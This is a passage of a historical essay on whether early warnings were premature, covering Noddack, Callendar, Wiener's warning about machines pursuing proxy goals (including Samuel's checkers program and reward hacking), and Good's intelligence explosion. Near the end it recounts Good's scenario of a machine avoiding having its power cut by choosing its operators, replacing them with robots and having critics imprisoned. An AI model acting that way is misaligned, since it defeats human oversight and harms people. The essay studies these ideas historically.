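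Noddack advised checking for the other elements before claiming a new one. This was ordinary good practice to a chemist and needed no new theory of the nucleus, but it looked like wasted work to a physicist who believed existing theory had already ruled those elements out. The title of Hook's chapter on the case, "Interdisciplinary Dissonance and Prematurity", fits this difference well.

The lack of a link was probably not the only reason physicists ignored Ida Noddack. Members of Fermi's group remembered discussing her paper but not why they set it aside. One of them, Emilio Segrè, later suggested that the Noddacks' mistaken claim to have found element 43 had made people distrust them. Holden thinks this cannot have mattered in 1934, because Segrè discovered the element only in 1937. But physicists could already have doubted the claim in 1934, because nobody had confirmed it. Others did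 not see the paper, which had appeared in a chemistry journal that few physicists knew. Pearson thinks Leo Szilard, who was looking for a nuclear chain reaction, would have pursued the idea at once if he had seen it.

### Guy Callendar and carbon dioxide

Guy Callendar was an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that people had added about 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, that three quarters of it was still there, and that it was warming the earth by 0.003°C a year. *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary in Archer and Pierrehumbert's collection *The Warming Papers* (2011), calls Callendar's paper "essentially three papers in one": carbon dioxide is rising, more of it warms the ground, and thermometer readings show the warming.

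Callendar did not mean this as a warning. He estimated that doubling carbon dioxide might cause 2°C of warming in the distant future, and he thought a little warming would do no harm. Others later based a warning on the same claims, each of which conflicted with an accepted belief.

Meteorologists doubted that carbon dioxide had risen. Old measurements varied with the wind, nearby factories and even flocks of sheep. Many scientists thought that detecting a real trend would take decades of careful monitoring. Charles David Keeling's precise measurements removed this objection much sooner, showing a rapid rise by the early 1960s.

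Most scientists also believed that extra carbon dioxide would not affect the temperature. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported that his assistant had shone infrared radiation through a tube of the gas. Removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation got through, so Ångström concluded that the gas already blocked all it could. Water vapour also seemed to block the same wavelengths. Scientists were wrong to treat the atmosphere as a single slab. Heat escapes to space from the thin, dry upper layers, and adding carbon dioxide there changes the heat balance even if the air below already absorbs all it can.

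Arrhenius had made much of this reply to Ångström, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4°C of warming, but he published this in a journal that few meteorologists read. A standard handbook of 1951 still stated that water vapour made the theory untenable. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass calculated that added carbon dioxide would significantly alter the balance of radiation. He also gave a test of his forecast, writing that the matter would be "firmly established" if both carbon dioxide and temperature had risen by the end of the century (quoted by the UN's climate panel, IPCC 2007).

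The third belief was that the oceans would absorb the extra gas. They contain about fifty times as much carbon as the air, so if all that water took up new carbon in proportion, only about 2 percent would stay in the air. Callendar replied that the surface water would soon fill up and that the deep ocean would take thousands of years to turn over, but nobody knew the rate. When a reviewer asked for more detail, he answered that his work on the question was eight times as long as the rest of the paper and that he had no room to publish it. His readers therefore could not see the missing link, even if he had it.

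In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess described how, when seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, a chain of reactions drives some of it back out, so the water needs to take up only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation suggests. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery*, Revelle had taped the crucial paragraph onto the draft, and most of the paper still reflected their earlier belief that the oceans were absorbing most of the gas. Two years later Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson explained the point clearly and combined it with the ocean's slow mixing.

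A rough calculation shows why both effects matter. Only about the top 2 percent of the ocean mixes quickly with the air, and it holds roughly as much carbon as the air does. If this layer took up carbon in proportion to what it holds, it would absorb half of any new gas. If it takes up only a tenth of that proportional amount, it absorbs 0.1 units for every unit that stays in the air, or about 9 percent of the total. Plants and deeper water also absorb some, so the share left in the air is actually closer to half, still far more than the 2 percent people had expected.

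Revelle worked from data that chemists had tabulated in the 1930s, so the link was arguably available in 1938, but it was hardly a simple step. As late as 1957, estimates of how long carbon dioxide stays in the air before it enters the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years. Callendar's claim that the gas would build up was premature for the meteorologists of 1938.

His critics' other objections had some merit. He ignored the heat that rising air carries upward, and he admitted that nobody could calculate how clouds would respond. His critics were also right to doubt that carbon dioxide explained the warming he had measured, which climate scientists now attribute mainly to natural causes. But some of the opposition concerned Callendar himself. Perkowitz (2021) reports in *The climate-change outsider* that meteorologists dismissed him as a "non-expert".

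The timing of carbon dioxide's effect on climate, and what to advise about it, remained unsettled even after the mechanism had been connected to accepted knowledge. Callendar and at first Revelle assumed that industry would go on emitting carbon dioxide at a constant rate, so they expected any large effect to be centuries away. Bolin and Eriksson assumed exponential growth in emissions and predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise about 25 percent by 2000. Yet in 1966 Revelle still wrote that people's attitude to the increase "should probably contain more curiosity than apprehension".

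### A procedure for diagnosis

To find out why people did not act on a warning, one can take each of its claims separately and go through four steps:

1. Fix the claim, the community and the date. "Callendar was premature" is too vague to test. "In 1938 meteorologists could not connect the claim that carbon dioxide would build up in the air" can be checked.
2. List what that community accepted, using textbooks, handbooks and reviews from the period rather than later memories.
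3. Try to build a chain from the list to the claim, and note where a step is missing or contradicts something on the list. A published result counts even if nobody had used it, provided that an ordinary member of the field could have taken the step.
4. Look at how people replied.

The replies come last because anyone who already knows that people ignored a claim will be tempted to go looking for missing links.

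If no chain of reasoning connected a claim to accepted knowledge, the claim was premature. If a chain was available and people who knew of it rejected the claim, this points to resistance. If nobody replied, this points to neglect. These categories can overlap, because prematurity concerns how a claim relates to accepted knowledge, while resistance and neglect describe what people did. For example, a premature claim can go unread, in which case its prematurity did not cause the lack of response.

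When a claim met with silence, the best evidence of why is who had read it. Fermi's group discussed Noddack's paper, so their inaction was not neglect, whereas Szilard's was. When critics did reply, their reasons help show whether the objection was scientific. Callendar's omission of rising air was a scientific objection that could have been raised against a professional meteorologist, but his lack of credentials was not. The response once someone supplied the missing link is also evidence. Physicists accepted fission within weeks, which suggests that the lack of a mechanism had been the main obstacle. Polanyi's theory of adsorption did not recover as quickly, so prematurity cannot be the whole explanation there.

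The most direct evidence of resistance would be a case in which the same people judged the same claim differently depending on who made it. The discovery of fission comes close. When Strassmann reported signs of barium in bombarded uranium in 1936, Meitner told him to leave the matter to the physicists and throw his results in the garbage can. When Hahn wrote to her about barium in 1938, Frisch suggested that it might be a mistake, and she replied that Hahn did not make mistakes like that. Hahn's greater eminence as a chemist may have swayed her. But the evidence had also improved, because Hahn and Strassmann had by then tried and failed to separate the substance from barium, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each factor changed her mind.

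## Was Wiener's warning premature in 1960?

Wiener wrote for the readers of *Science*, who worked in every field, but the people best placed to act on his warning built and programmed computers. By May 1960 they could have connected all of his four claims except the one about dominance to accepted knowledge, using their own papers and those of control engineers and operations researchers.

### Strategies the programmer did not foresee

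In July 1959, ten months before Wiener's article, Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* how his program learned. To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then worked back from those scores to the best move available, assuming that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. The scoring formula had a term for the advantage in pieces and 16 other terms, each with its own weight. Samuel supplied 38 candidates for those 16 places, but did not build in how much each one mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have.

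Samuel needed a way to test the program's weights without waiting for the end of the game. He reasoned that a crude formula does less harm the further ahead the program looks. So the program saved its score for each position and compared it, one move later, with the score it then got by looking ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had scored a position at 4 and that looking ahead a move later gave 10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +6, so the position was better than the formula had indicated. Terms that had counted in the position's favour deserved more weight, and terms that had counted against it deserved less. A negative delta reversed the correction. The program kept a running record of how well each term's sign agreed with delta's and set the weights from that record. When a term had ranked last eight times, the program replaced it with one of the 22 in reserve.

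The program practised against itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost a few games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from weights that weren't working.

Wiener's account differs from Samuel's in two details, but neither affects Wiener's claim. Samuel concluded that a program could learn to play better checkers than its author after "8 or 10 hours" of machine time, while Wiener gave 10 to 20 hours and cited no source. Samuel usually limited the machine to about 30 seconds a move. At that limit, his first series of practice games, 28 games averaging 68 moves, would have taken nearly 16 hours, which is within Wiener's range. Wiener also described a machine that reviews old games to find weights that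 fit the wins, whereas Samuel's program made its corrections move by move.

Samuel's observations support the claim well. During those 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign. The program never learned to play conventionally. Its openings were weak and its middle game was good, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel had withheld standard openings and other human advice, so he had not written this style of play into the program. Wiener acknowledged that the program's originality was limited. It could only weigh features from Samuel's list, and Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it invent its own.

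Wiener's claim that machines could develop unforeseen strategies was therefore not premature for anyone who followed this work, because Samuel had already demonstrated it. Samuel did expect some disbelief, and recommended checkers for showing machine learning "to the unbelieving". Wiener also inferred that the machine had escaped its maker's completely effective control, but this inference was weaker. Samuel could manually restore an earlier set of weights if the learning seemed to be going wrong, and he later rejected the inference in print.

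### Corrections that come too late

Wiener's lag claim has a close relative in control engineering. In a feedback system, a person or device measures how far the system is from its target and acts to close the gap. Suppose a vat that has been at the right temperature suddenly becomes 8 degrees too hot. Every minute, an operator changes the temperature by exactly the error he reads on a dial. If the dial is up to date, he removes the whole error in one minute. If the dial lags, he subtracts an old error from the present one:

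next error = present error − error shown on the dial

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading up to date | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading 1 minute old | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Reading 2 minutes old | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −16 | −16 | −8 | 8 | 24 | 32 |

If the operator's reading is one minute old, he keeps cooling the vat after it has reached its target, and the temperature swings back and forth indefinitely. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings grow, and after ten minutes the vat is 32 degrees too hot, compared with 8 degrees if he had done nothing. He can avoid the swings by removing only a quarter of the error he reads, which brings the vat within about a degree of its target by the sixth minute and keeps it there, even with the two-minute delay. But correcting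 this gently takes time, which someone supervising a fast machine may not have.

Programmers knew about this effect too. An early version of the checkers program compared a saved score, computed with the weights before a correction, with a score computed after it. This caused oscillation, which Samuel likened to "the instability induced in electrical circuits by long delays in a feedback loop". He didn't explain the comparison or cite a source for it, so he evidently expected readers of IBM's research journal to recognise it.

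Wiener's claim also requires that machines do some tasks much faster than people, which he said was "now generally admitted", and that people need time to understand what a machine is doing. Samuel's tests show the second point on a small scale. The program's learning was erratic throughout the first series, and Samuel identified some of the reasons only by analysing the results. One was that an opponent's bad moves often led the program to change its weights wrongly.

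Nothing depended on those games, and a person could easily keep up with a machine that took half a minute over each move and printed the result. A lag is dangerous only when the machine's actions are fast and hard to undo. Wiener had no example of a learning machine like that, although he thought non-learning automata were probably already in use for push-button war. But his claim about the lag does not depend on such an example, and it was not premature, because by 1960 every step towards it was ordinary engineering.

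### A score that stands in for the aim

Wiener illustrated his wrong-purpose claim mostly with folk tales. A programmer could have reached it without them:

1. A learning program changes its behaviour to raise a score that someone has written into it.
2. Only the written score affects the training, whatever its author had in mind.
3. The score is usually a stand-in, because the program cannot compute the real aim.
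4. Behaviour that raises a stand-in can damage the aim.
5. So a program can get steadily better at its score while serving its owner worse.

Samuel's paper supports most of this chain by itself. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move. The program could seldom look far enough ahead to test for that, so Samuel had it compare the two players' piece counts instead. He fixed the sign of this term himself. He wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and training would only make it better at giving them away.

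One of Samuel's footnotes comes even closer to Wiener's point. Training pushed the program's score for each position towards the score it later got by looking ahead. A formula that counted the squares on the board would match the two scores perfectly, since the number never changes, but it would be useless for choosing a move. Samuel prevented this simple form of what researchers now call reward hacking by forcing the program to keep the term for pieces.

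The remaining step, that a stand-in can damage the aim, was familiar in operations research, which uses scientific methods to choose how to run something such as a factory or a convoy. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953), an economist at the RAND Corporation, explained that analysts cannot measure a firm's or a government's real objective directly, so they must rely on an approximate indicator. He warned that optimising in this incomplete way may sometimes give "worse results than flipping coins". One of his examples was a sales department that tries to maximise sales per dollar of selling expense.

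Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm keeps 40 cents of every dollar of sales before selling costs. If the department spends $10 to sell $100 of goods, its ratio is 10 and the firm makes $40 − $10 = $30. If it spends $50 to sell $300 of goods, its ratio falls to 6 but the firm makes $120 − $50 = $70. The department therefore scores better by spending $10, even though the firm makes $40 less.

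McKean's RAND colleague Charles Hitch gave a military example in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956). A navy that judges its anti-submarine formations by how well they stop submarines from getting through can probably do best by keeping all its ships in harbour. If it can't do that, its next best option is to pack the escorts into extremely dense screens, which leaves too few screens to protect much shipping across the Atlantic. Hitch told his colleagues to beware of any criterion that needs one constraint after another to stop it giving absurd results. His example is very close to Wiener's war machine that wins on points and sacrifices the country, and he published it four years before Wiener's warning.

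V. F. Ridgway collected similar cases from ordinary workplaces in 1956. In a summary of his paper, the accounting professor James R. Martin describes employment interviewers whose agency judged them by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. Managers who tried to set monthly production records neglected repairs. Ridgway also found that combining several measures into one weighted total, as Samuel's formula does, did not reliably solve the problem. An Air Force measure of this kind set crews against one another and lowered morale.

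Ridgway's cases support Wiener less directly than Hitch's example does. An interviewer who rushes may know what the agency wants but put his own record first. Hitch's example requires no selfish motive. The navy stays in harbour because staying there best satisfies the criterion, and a machine that optimised the same criterion would recommend it too.

Operations researchers had heard this point, but it is less clear that they had accepted it. Hitch complained that most of them avoided the problem of choosing criteria, and he suspected that they thought it not quite respectable as science. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), he had written that they usually took the first plausible criterion that came to mind. But this is evidence that they neglected the point, not that they disbelieved it. Hitch made his 1956 remarks in support of the previous speaker at the Operations Research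 Society's annual meeting, and McKean called his own message "by no means original".

Programmers may not have read much of this literature, but at least one of them, Herbert Simon, had been thinking about the problem since before there were computers to program. Simon co-wrote a 1958 paper on chess programs that Samuel cites. In 1938 he and Clarence Ridley had published a book on how to evaluate city services such as police and libraries. According to a later review, *Holding Accountability to Account*, they concluded that numerical measures were mostly inappropriate because the services' objectives were so hard to define.

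The wrong-purpose claim was therefore connected to accepted knowledge in 1960 by a short chain of reasoning, and every step was in print. This reasoning shows that a learning program can pursue the wrong purpose, but not how much harm would follow, which depends on what people put the program in charge of. Samuel's method needed a task with definite, known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems had no such rules.

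### Skill at checkers and power over people

Wiener's Greek slave could run his master's affairs because he understood all kinds of affairs. No program of 1960 had anything close to that breadth of understanding. Samuel's method required new programming for every new application. He mentioned an alternative that might lead to general-purpose learning machines, an artificial neural network trained by reward and punishment. But he compared the networks that engineers could build with the nervous systems of animals, and thought there was "a long way to go" before such devices became practical. The checkers program could affect the world only by reporting its moves on console lights and a printer. Even the much improved version described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

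A more versatile program would not have been enough to connect the claim to accepted knowledge either. Losing to a better player does not put someone under that player's control, and no field had an accepted account of how a machine's skill would lead to control over people. The analogy with slavery doesn't provide one. A slave's intelligence threatens his master because the slave has wishes of his own, but Samuel's program had only the goal that Samuel had given it.

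Wiener did offer one technical argument. He ranked machines by levels, borrowing from Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types. A machine at the lowest level follows a fixed policy, and one at the next level improves its policy by learning. At a higher level, a chess player judges how much of the past remains relevant to choosing a policy. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to the levels that engineers could build. But the lack of a known limit is a poor reason to expect progress, and Samuel had not yet solved the much smaller problem of getting a program to invent its own scoring terms.

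Operations research might have suggested a better argument. Hitch described analysts who run their machines on every criterion they can think of, then leave the customer, who understands even less than they do, to choose among the results. McKean thought the researcher should usually pick the criterion himself. Either way, a customer who cannot follow an analysis gives up part of the decision to whoever produces it. Someone could have predicted that people would also defer to machines that advised them, even if the machines did not want power. In 1960, though, this would have been speculation about advice on subjects that no program could handle.

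The dominance claim was premature because it was unconnected to what computer scientists knew, though nothing they firmly believed ruled it out for all future machines. Wiener also expected the brain to keep some advantage for a long time, which made the claim even harder to test.

### What could a reader have done with it?

There is a good case that none of Wiener's claims were connected. Stent judged whether geneticists appreciated Avery's work by whether they could do much with it. Wiener's article does badly on this test, because a programmer could have agreed with all of it and kept working exactly as before. Wiener cited no paper, did not name Samuel, proposed no experiment, and relied on fables where a programmer would have wanted a method. At the end of the article, he advised scientists to use "the full strength of our imagination" to work out where their new techniques might lead.

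But a claim can connect to accepted knowledge even if its author explains the connection poorly. Samuel's paper contained the steps, whether or not Wiener pointed to them. Someone with access to Samuel's program could also have run an experiment by training it on a deliberately bad stand-in for winning, such as being ahead in pieces after 20 moves, and counting how many full games it won as training went on. This would have needed no new theory or better computer. It may have seemed too obvious to be worth the machine time, since a programmer who saw the program losing could change the score and start again.

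The objection is much stronger against Wiener's advice. He urged people to be "quite sure" of a machine's purpose, which would require a way to check a score against an aim. Hitch had admitted that operations research had no theory for choosing good criteria, and he thought that in many cases analysts knew only enough to tell "the good from the very bad". That was enough for checkers, where anyone could see who had won, but would not have been for a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war, because, as Wiener pointed out, nobody could collect the experience needed to test it.

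## Was Good's warning premature in 1965?

Wiener could point to a checkers program in 1960, but Good had no comparable example in 1965. No machine designed other machines, and none came near a clever person's general ability, so he reasoned from a definition. A conclusion that follows from a definition doesn't need to connect to what a field accepts, so it cannot be premature in Stent's sense. Whether Good's warning was premature therefore depends on how much of his argument follows from his definition and how much needs facts about the world. Researchers in computing and artificial intelligence, the main audience for *Advances in Computers*, were best placed to judge those facts.

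### What the definition proves

With its unstated steps written out, Good's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design machines better than any person can.
4. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
5. That machine can design one more intelligent than itself.
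6. Its successors can do the same, quickly enough and for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind.
7. People need never invent anything again, provided that the first machine is docile.

The first step is the definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third follows from the first two. The fourth is a claim about what engineers can do, so a definition can't establish it.

The fifth step is plausible, but it does not necessarily follow. People designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. But Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", and no one person designs a computer. A machine could surpass every engineer individually and still do worse than the thousands of specialists who built it together. The step also assumes that a better machine is possible.

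The sixth step depends the most on facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine has an ability of 100 and designs a successor with an ability of 110. If each gain is half the one before, the next machines reach 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none reaches 120.

When Good wrote of an explosion, he was making a factual claim about speed, which a definition of intelligence cannot establish. In a footnote to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter in a collection of scientists' speculations, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed before.

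### Could people build the first machine?

Good recalled that when Turing asked in 1950 whether computers could think, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible. The usual argument was that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to, but by 1962 Good thought this was becoming less convincing. Programs had played checkers and proved elementary theorems, sometimes more neatly than their programmers would have.

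His example was the theorem that a triangle AOB with two equal sides, OA and OB, also has equal angles at its base. A common school proof draws a line down the middle. The proof Good credited to a program instead compares the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA. The two triangles have equal sides and the same angle at O, so they match, and the base angles are equal. Good admitted, though, that programs had not yet produced much original thought.

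None of these programs designed programs. Good had distinguished two kinds of learning in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that a system learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. In what he called learning of type II, the system also improves its method of improving that procedure. Samuel's checkers program learned in the first sense, because it adjusted its own weights. But when its method of adjusting them made the weights oscillate, Samuel corrected the method himself. An intelligence explosion would require the machine to improve its learning method without him.

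Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a neural network. The best-known network of the time was the perceptron, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In its simplest form, a grid of sensors feeds a layer of units through random connections, and each unit contributes to one of two responses. The experimenter chooses which response to reinforce, and reinforcement increases the weight of the active units that contribute to it.

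According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography *Irving John (Jack) Good*, IBM employed Good as a consultant for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the perceptron. Colleagues had told him that Rosenblatt had said at a symposium that his new mathematics replaced his old mathematics, and that the new mathematics was also wrong. As far as Good knew, nobody had properly reported the experiments. A perceptron could apparently tell whether a shape was on the left or the right, and was rumoured to tell squares from circles. Good listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions, but he still thought the research was worth doing.

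Good based his own machine's design on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a thought corresponds to activity in a large assembly of neurons, and that use strengthens the connections within the assembly. Good added that smaller parts of an assembly, or subassemblies, stay active after the whole has faded and help determine which assembly becomes active next.

He illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. The digit 6 occurs many times in π, with different digits after it, so someone who remembers only that 6 came last can't tell what comes next. But if the last six digits were 415926, the next one is 5. If part of each digit's assembly stays active long enough, together those parts can determine the 5.

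The theory explained several facts about memory, but it was a weak basis for engineering. Good called Hebb's original theory speculative, and it had already needed repair. Hebb had left out inhibition, by which some neurons stop others from firing, and his student P. M. Milner pointed out that without it an active assembly would spread until it filled the whole cortex. Good also admitted that nobody knew what settings a network needs to behave intelligently, so a designer could only guess which features of the cortex to copy. This mattered because Good thought a well-designed machine might need a billion components, while a careless design might need ten thousand times as many to do as well.

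The claim that people can build an ultraintelligent machine therefore has two parts to judge. The first, that such a machine is possible in principle, was not premature. Physiologists had a rough account of how neurons fire, simple artificial units could imitate it, and electronic parts were much faster than nerve cells. Not everyone accepted that thinking is a physical process in the brain, but anyone who did could reason in a few steps from these facts to a machine that thinks, and then to one with more or faster parts than a brain.

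The claim that engineers could build the machine within a few decades was premature. It needed a link between a network that might recognise squares and one that could do everything a person can. Good had written that without advances in theory, the work might require a prohibitive number of experiments, which is hard to reconcile with his confident forecasts.

Good made several forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the machines that would transform science would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century, and Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected one within a few decades. All the dates he gave passed without such a machine. He based the forecasts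 largely on counts of neurons and the likely speed of components, but even exact figures would not have shown anyone how to connect the components.

### Would each machine speed up the next?

Someone might object that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had already answered this in his work on automata that build other automata. lukeprog (2012) quotes the main passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. In 1948 von Neumann wrote that simple automata can produce only less complicated ones, but that above a certain level of complication they can reproduce themselves or build something higher. In lectures the next year, he said that above this critical size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

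This is very close to Good's idea. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that von Neumann was interested in self-reproduction mainly as a way to produce complex automata that could solve real problems. But Good's chapter cites neither von Neumann nor Wiener, and the lectures were published only in 1966, in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and edited.

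Von Neumann's work did for Good's claim roughly what Chargaff's measurements did for Avery's. It removed a reason for disbelief without giving a reason to believe. Von Neumann said the process can become explosive if someone arranges it properly. He did not say how quickly a machine's design skill would grow, and a more complex machine is not necessarily a more able one.

A simple equation shows what was missing:

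dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the capability of the best machine and t is time in years, so dI/dt is the rate at which capability grows. The constant c sets the pace at the start, and k measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. Suppose that machines take over their own design when I = 1, and that c = 0.1 a year. Capability then starts out growing by 10 percent a year whatever the value of k, but the later results differ greatly:

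| k | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 4 | no finite value |

If k is 0.5, machines that are four times as capable make progress only twice as fast, because the square root of 4 is 2, so growth in capability slows from 10 percent a year to 5 percent. If k is 1, the speed of progress rises in proportion to capability, and growth stays at 10 percent a year indefinitely. If k is 1.5, machines that are four times as capable make progress eight times as fast, so growth rises to 20 percent a year and keeps rising.

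The solution for k = 1 is I = e^(ct). For any other k it is

I = [1 + (1 − k)·c·t]^(1/(1 − k))

With k = 1.5 and c = 0.1, this becomes I = 1/(1 − 0.05t)². The denominator reaches zero at 20 years, so capability becomes infinite. No real machine can be infinitely capable, so the equation must fail before then, presumably because the machines reach a physical limit, but by then they may have far surpassed human ability.

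Nobody in 1965 could measure k. Researchers had no agreed scale for I, and machines contributed almost nothing to their own design, so there was no feedback to observe. Even with a self-improving machine and a perfect scale, a researcher could have learned little in the first year, because the three values after one year differ by less than 1 percent. AI did not speed up AI research enough for anyone to try to measure the effect until much later.

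Good did have some indirect evidence. In 1962 he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but spent only about a million of them on human forms. He concluded that the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as intelligent as a baby would cost many times more than one as intelligent as the lizard, but a machine as intelligent as the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

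This argument gives some reason to think that the step from ordinary to exceptional ability costs little, and it is better than Good's unsupported 1965 guess about doubling the cost. But it provides very little evidence about k, since Newton was far better at physics than his neighbours and still could not build a better brain.

Other evidence pointed the other way, some of it in the same chapter. Good noted that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large, though he preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, although he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If there was one, he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. In a note at the end of the chapter, the editor warned that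 some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. If designing better minds is one of those problems, k is low.

The history of technology does not settle the question either. People have long used tools to make better tools. *Fund UberTool?*, a much later essay, describes such loops as a source of growth but observes that periods of especially rapid mutual improvement usually end quickly. This is a reason to expect shrinking gains in general, but it is weaker evidence about Good's machine, because people worked out how to improve earlier tools, while Good's machine would design its successor itself.

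Good's statement that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong. His passage amounts to a proof only up to its third step, that the machine designs better than any person does. Some readers have nevertheless treated the explosion as almost a logical truth. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, calls the passage "a simple and elegant proof". If he were right, the claim could not have been premature.

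A later version of the claim depends more visibly on facts. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity. The definition of a human-level machine doesn't guarantee that it designs machines better than people do, so anyone arguing for this version has to show why it would improve so quickly. Good relied on his guess about doubling the cost for the same step.

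The explosion claim was premature in 1965 because it was unconnected to what researchers accepted, although nothing they accepted contradicted it. A better objection to this verdict is that computer scientists already understood growth that feeds on itself from compound interest and nuclear chain reactions. But they could have written down the equation with k = 0.5 as easily as with k = 1.5, and their knowledge of computers gave them no way to choose. The verdict would stand whether or not an explosion ever happens.

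### A machine that explains how to control it

Good did not estimate how likely people were to meet the docility proviso. In 1959 he had written more directly that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1965 he was relying on the machine to tell people how to keep it under control.

But people would have to trust the machine before they could safely follow its instructions, and they could not easily check its advice, since by definition it understands the subject better than they do. A more charitable reading of Good's phrase "docile enough" is that the first machine need only be an honest adviser, which could then help people control it and its successors. Someone would still have to make that first machine honest. Good kept to the same approach in a 1982 paper that lukeprog quotes, suggesting that one way to design an ethical machine might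 be to build an ultraintelligent one first and ask it to solve the philosophical problems.

The doubt behind Good's proviso was not premature. Good expected people to train the machine through reward and punishment, so the reasoning that supports Wiener's wrong-purpose claim applies here too. A researcher could have used that reasoning to conclude that training alone does not guarantee docility, although Good did not make the connection.

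The suggested remedy was premature, since nobody had a way to tell whether a machine cleverer than its examiners was giving honest advice. The chapter also doesn't explain how a machine that was not docile would get its way. Good answered this five years later, in a passage of the 1970 paper that lukeprog also quotes. Some people had suggested being ready to cut the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed or even imprisoned.

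In this story the machine needs no weapons or body at first, because it gets power from people who keep taking its advice. Wiener's 1960 claim about dominance lacked such a mechanism. Good had no evidence that a machine would do any of these things, but he did describe steps that others could examine and try to block.

### How far was it a warning?

In 1965 Good advised building the machine soon. Barrat points out that people who quote the passage on the intelligence explosion nearly always omit both the docility proviso and the chapter's opening sentence about the survival of man. A computer scientist who agreed with the chapter would have had a reason to work faster but no new way to work more safely. Good resembles Callendar, who welcomed a little warming and whose claims others later used in a warning.

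The resemblance is only partial, because Good saw the danger himself. In the 1959 report he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought an artificial brain would probably not be much use until it neared some critical size, so people might go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore recommended more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

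In 1962 Good proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He was not very worried about the Cold War. If America and Russia each built a machine, he expected the two to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

Good's 1970 paper is a much clearer warning than his widely quoted 1965 chapter. In the later paper, he argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine deserved attention, because the consequences would be enormous. He wanted someone to start an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

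He went further in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Good wrote a short third-person autobiography for the occasion, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat after Good's death. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 chapter and wrote that he now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

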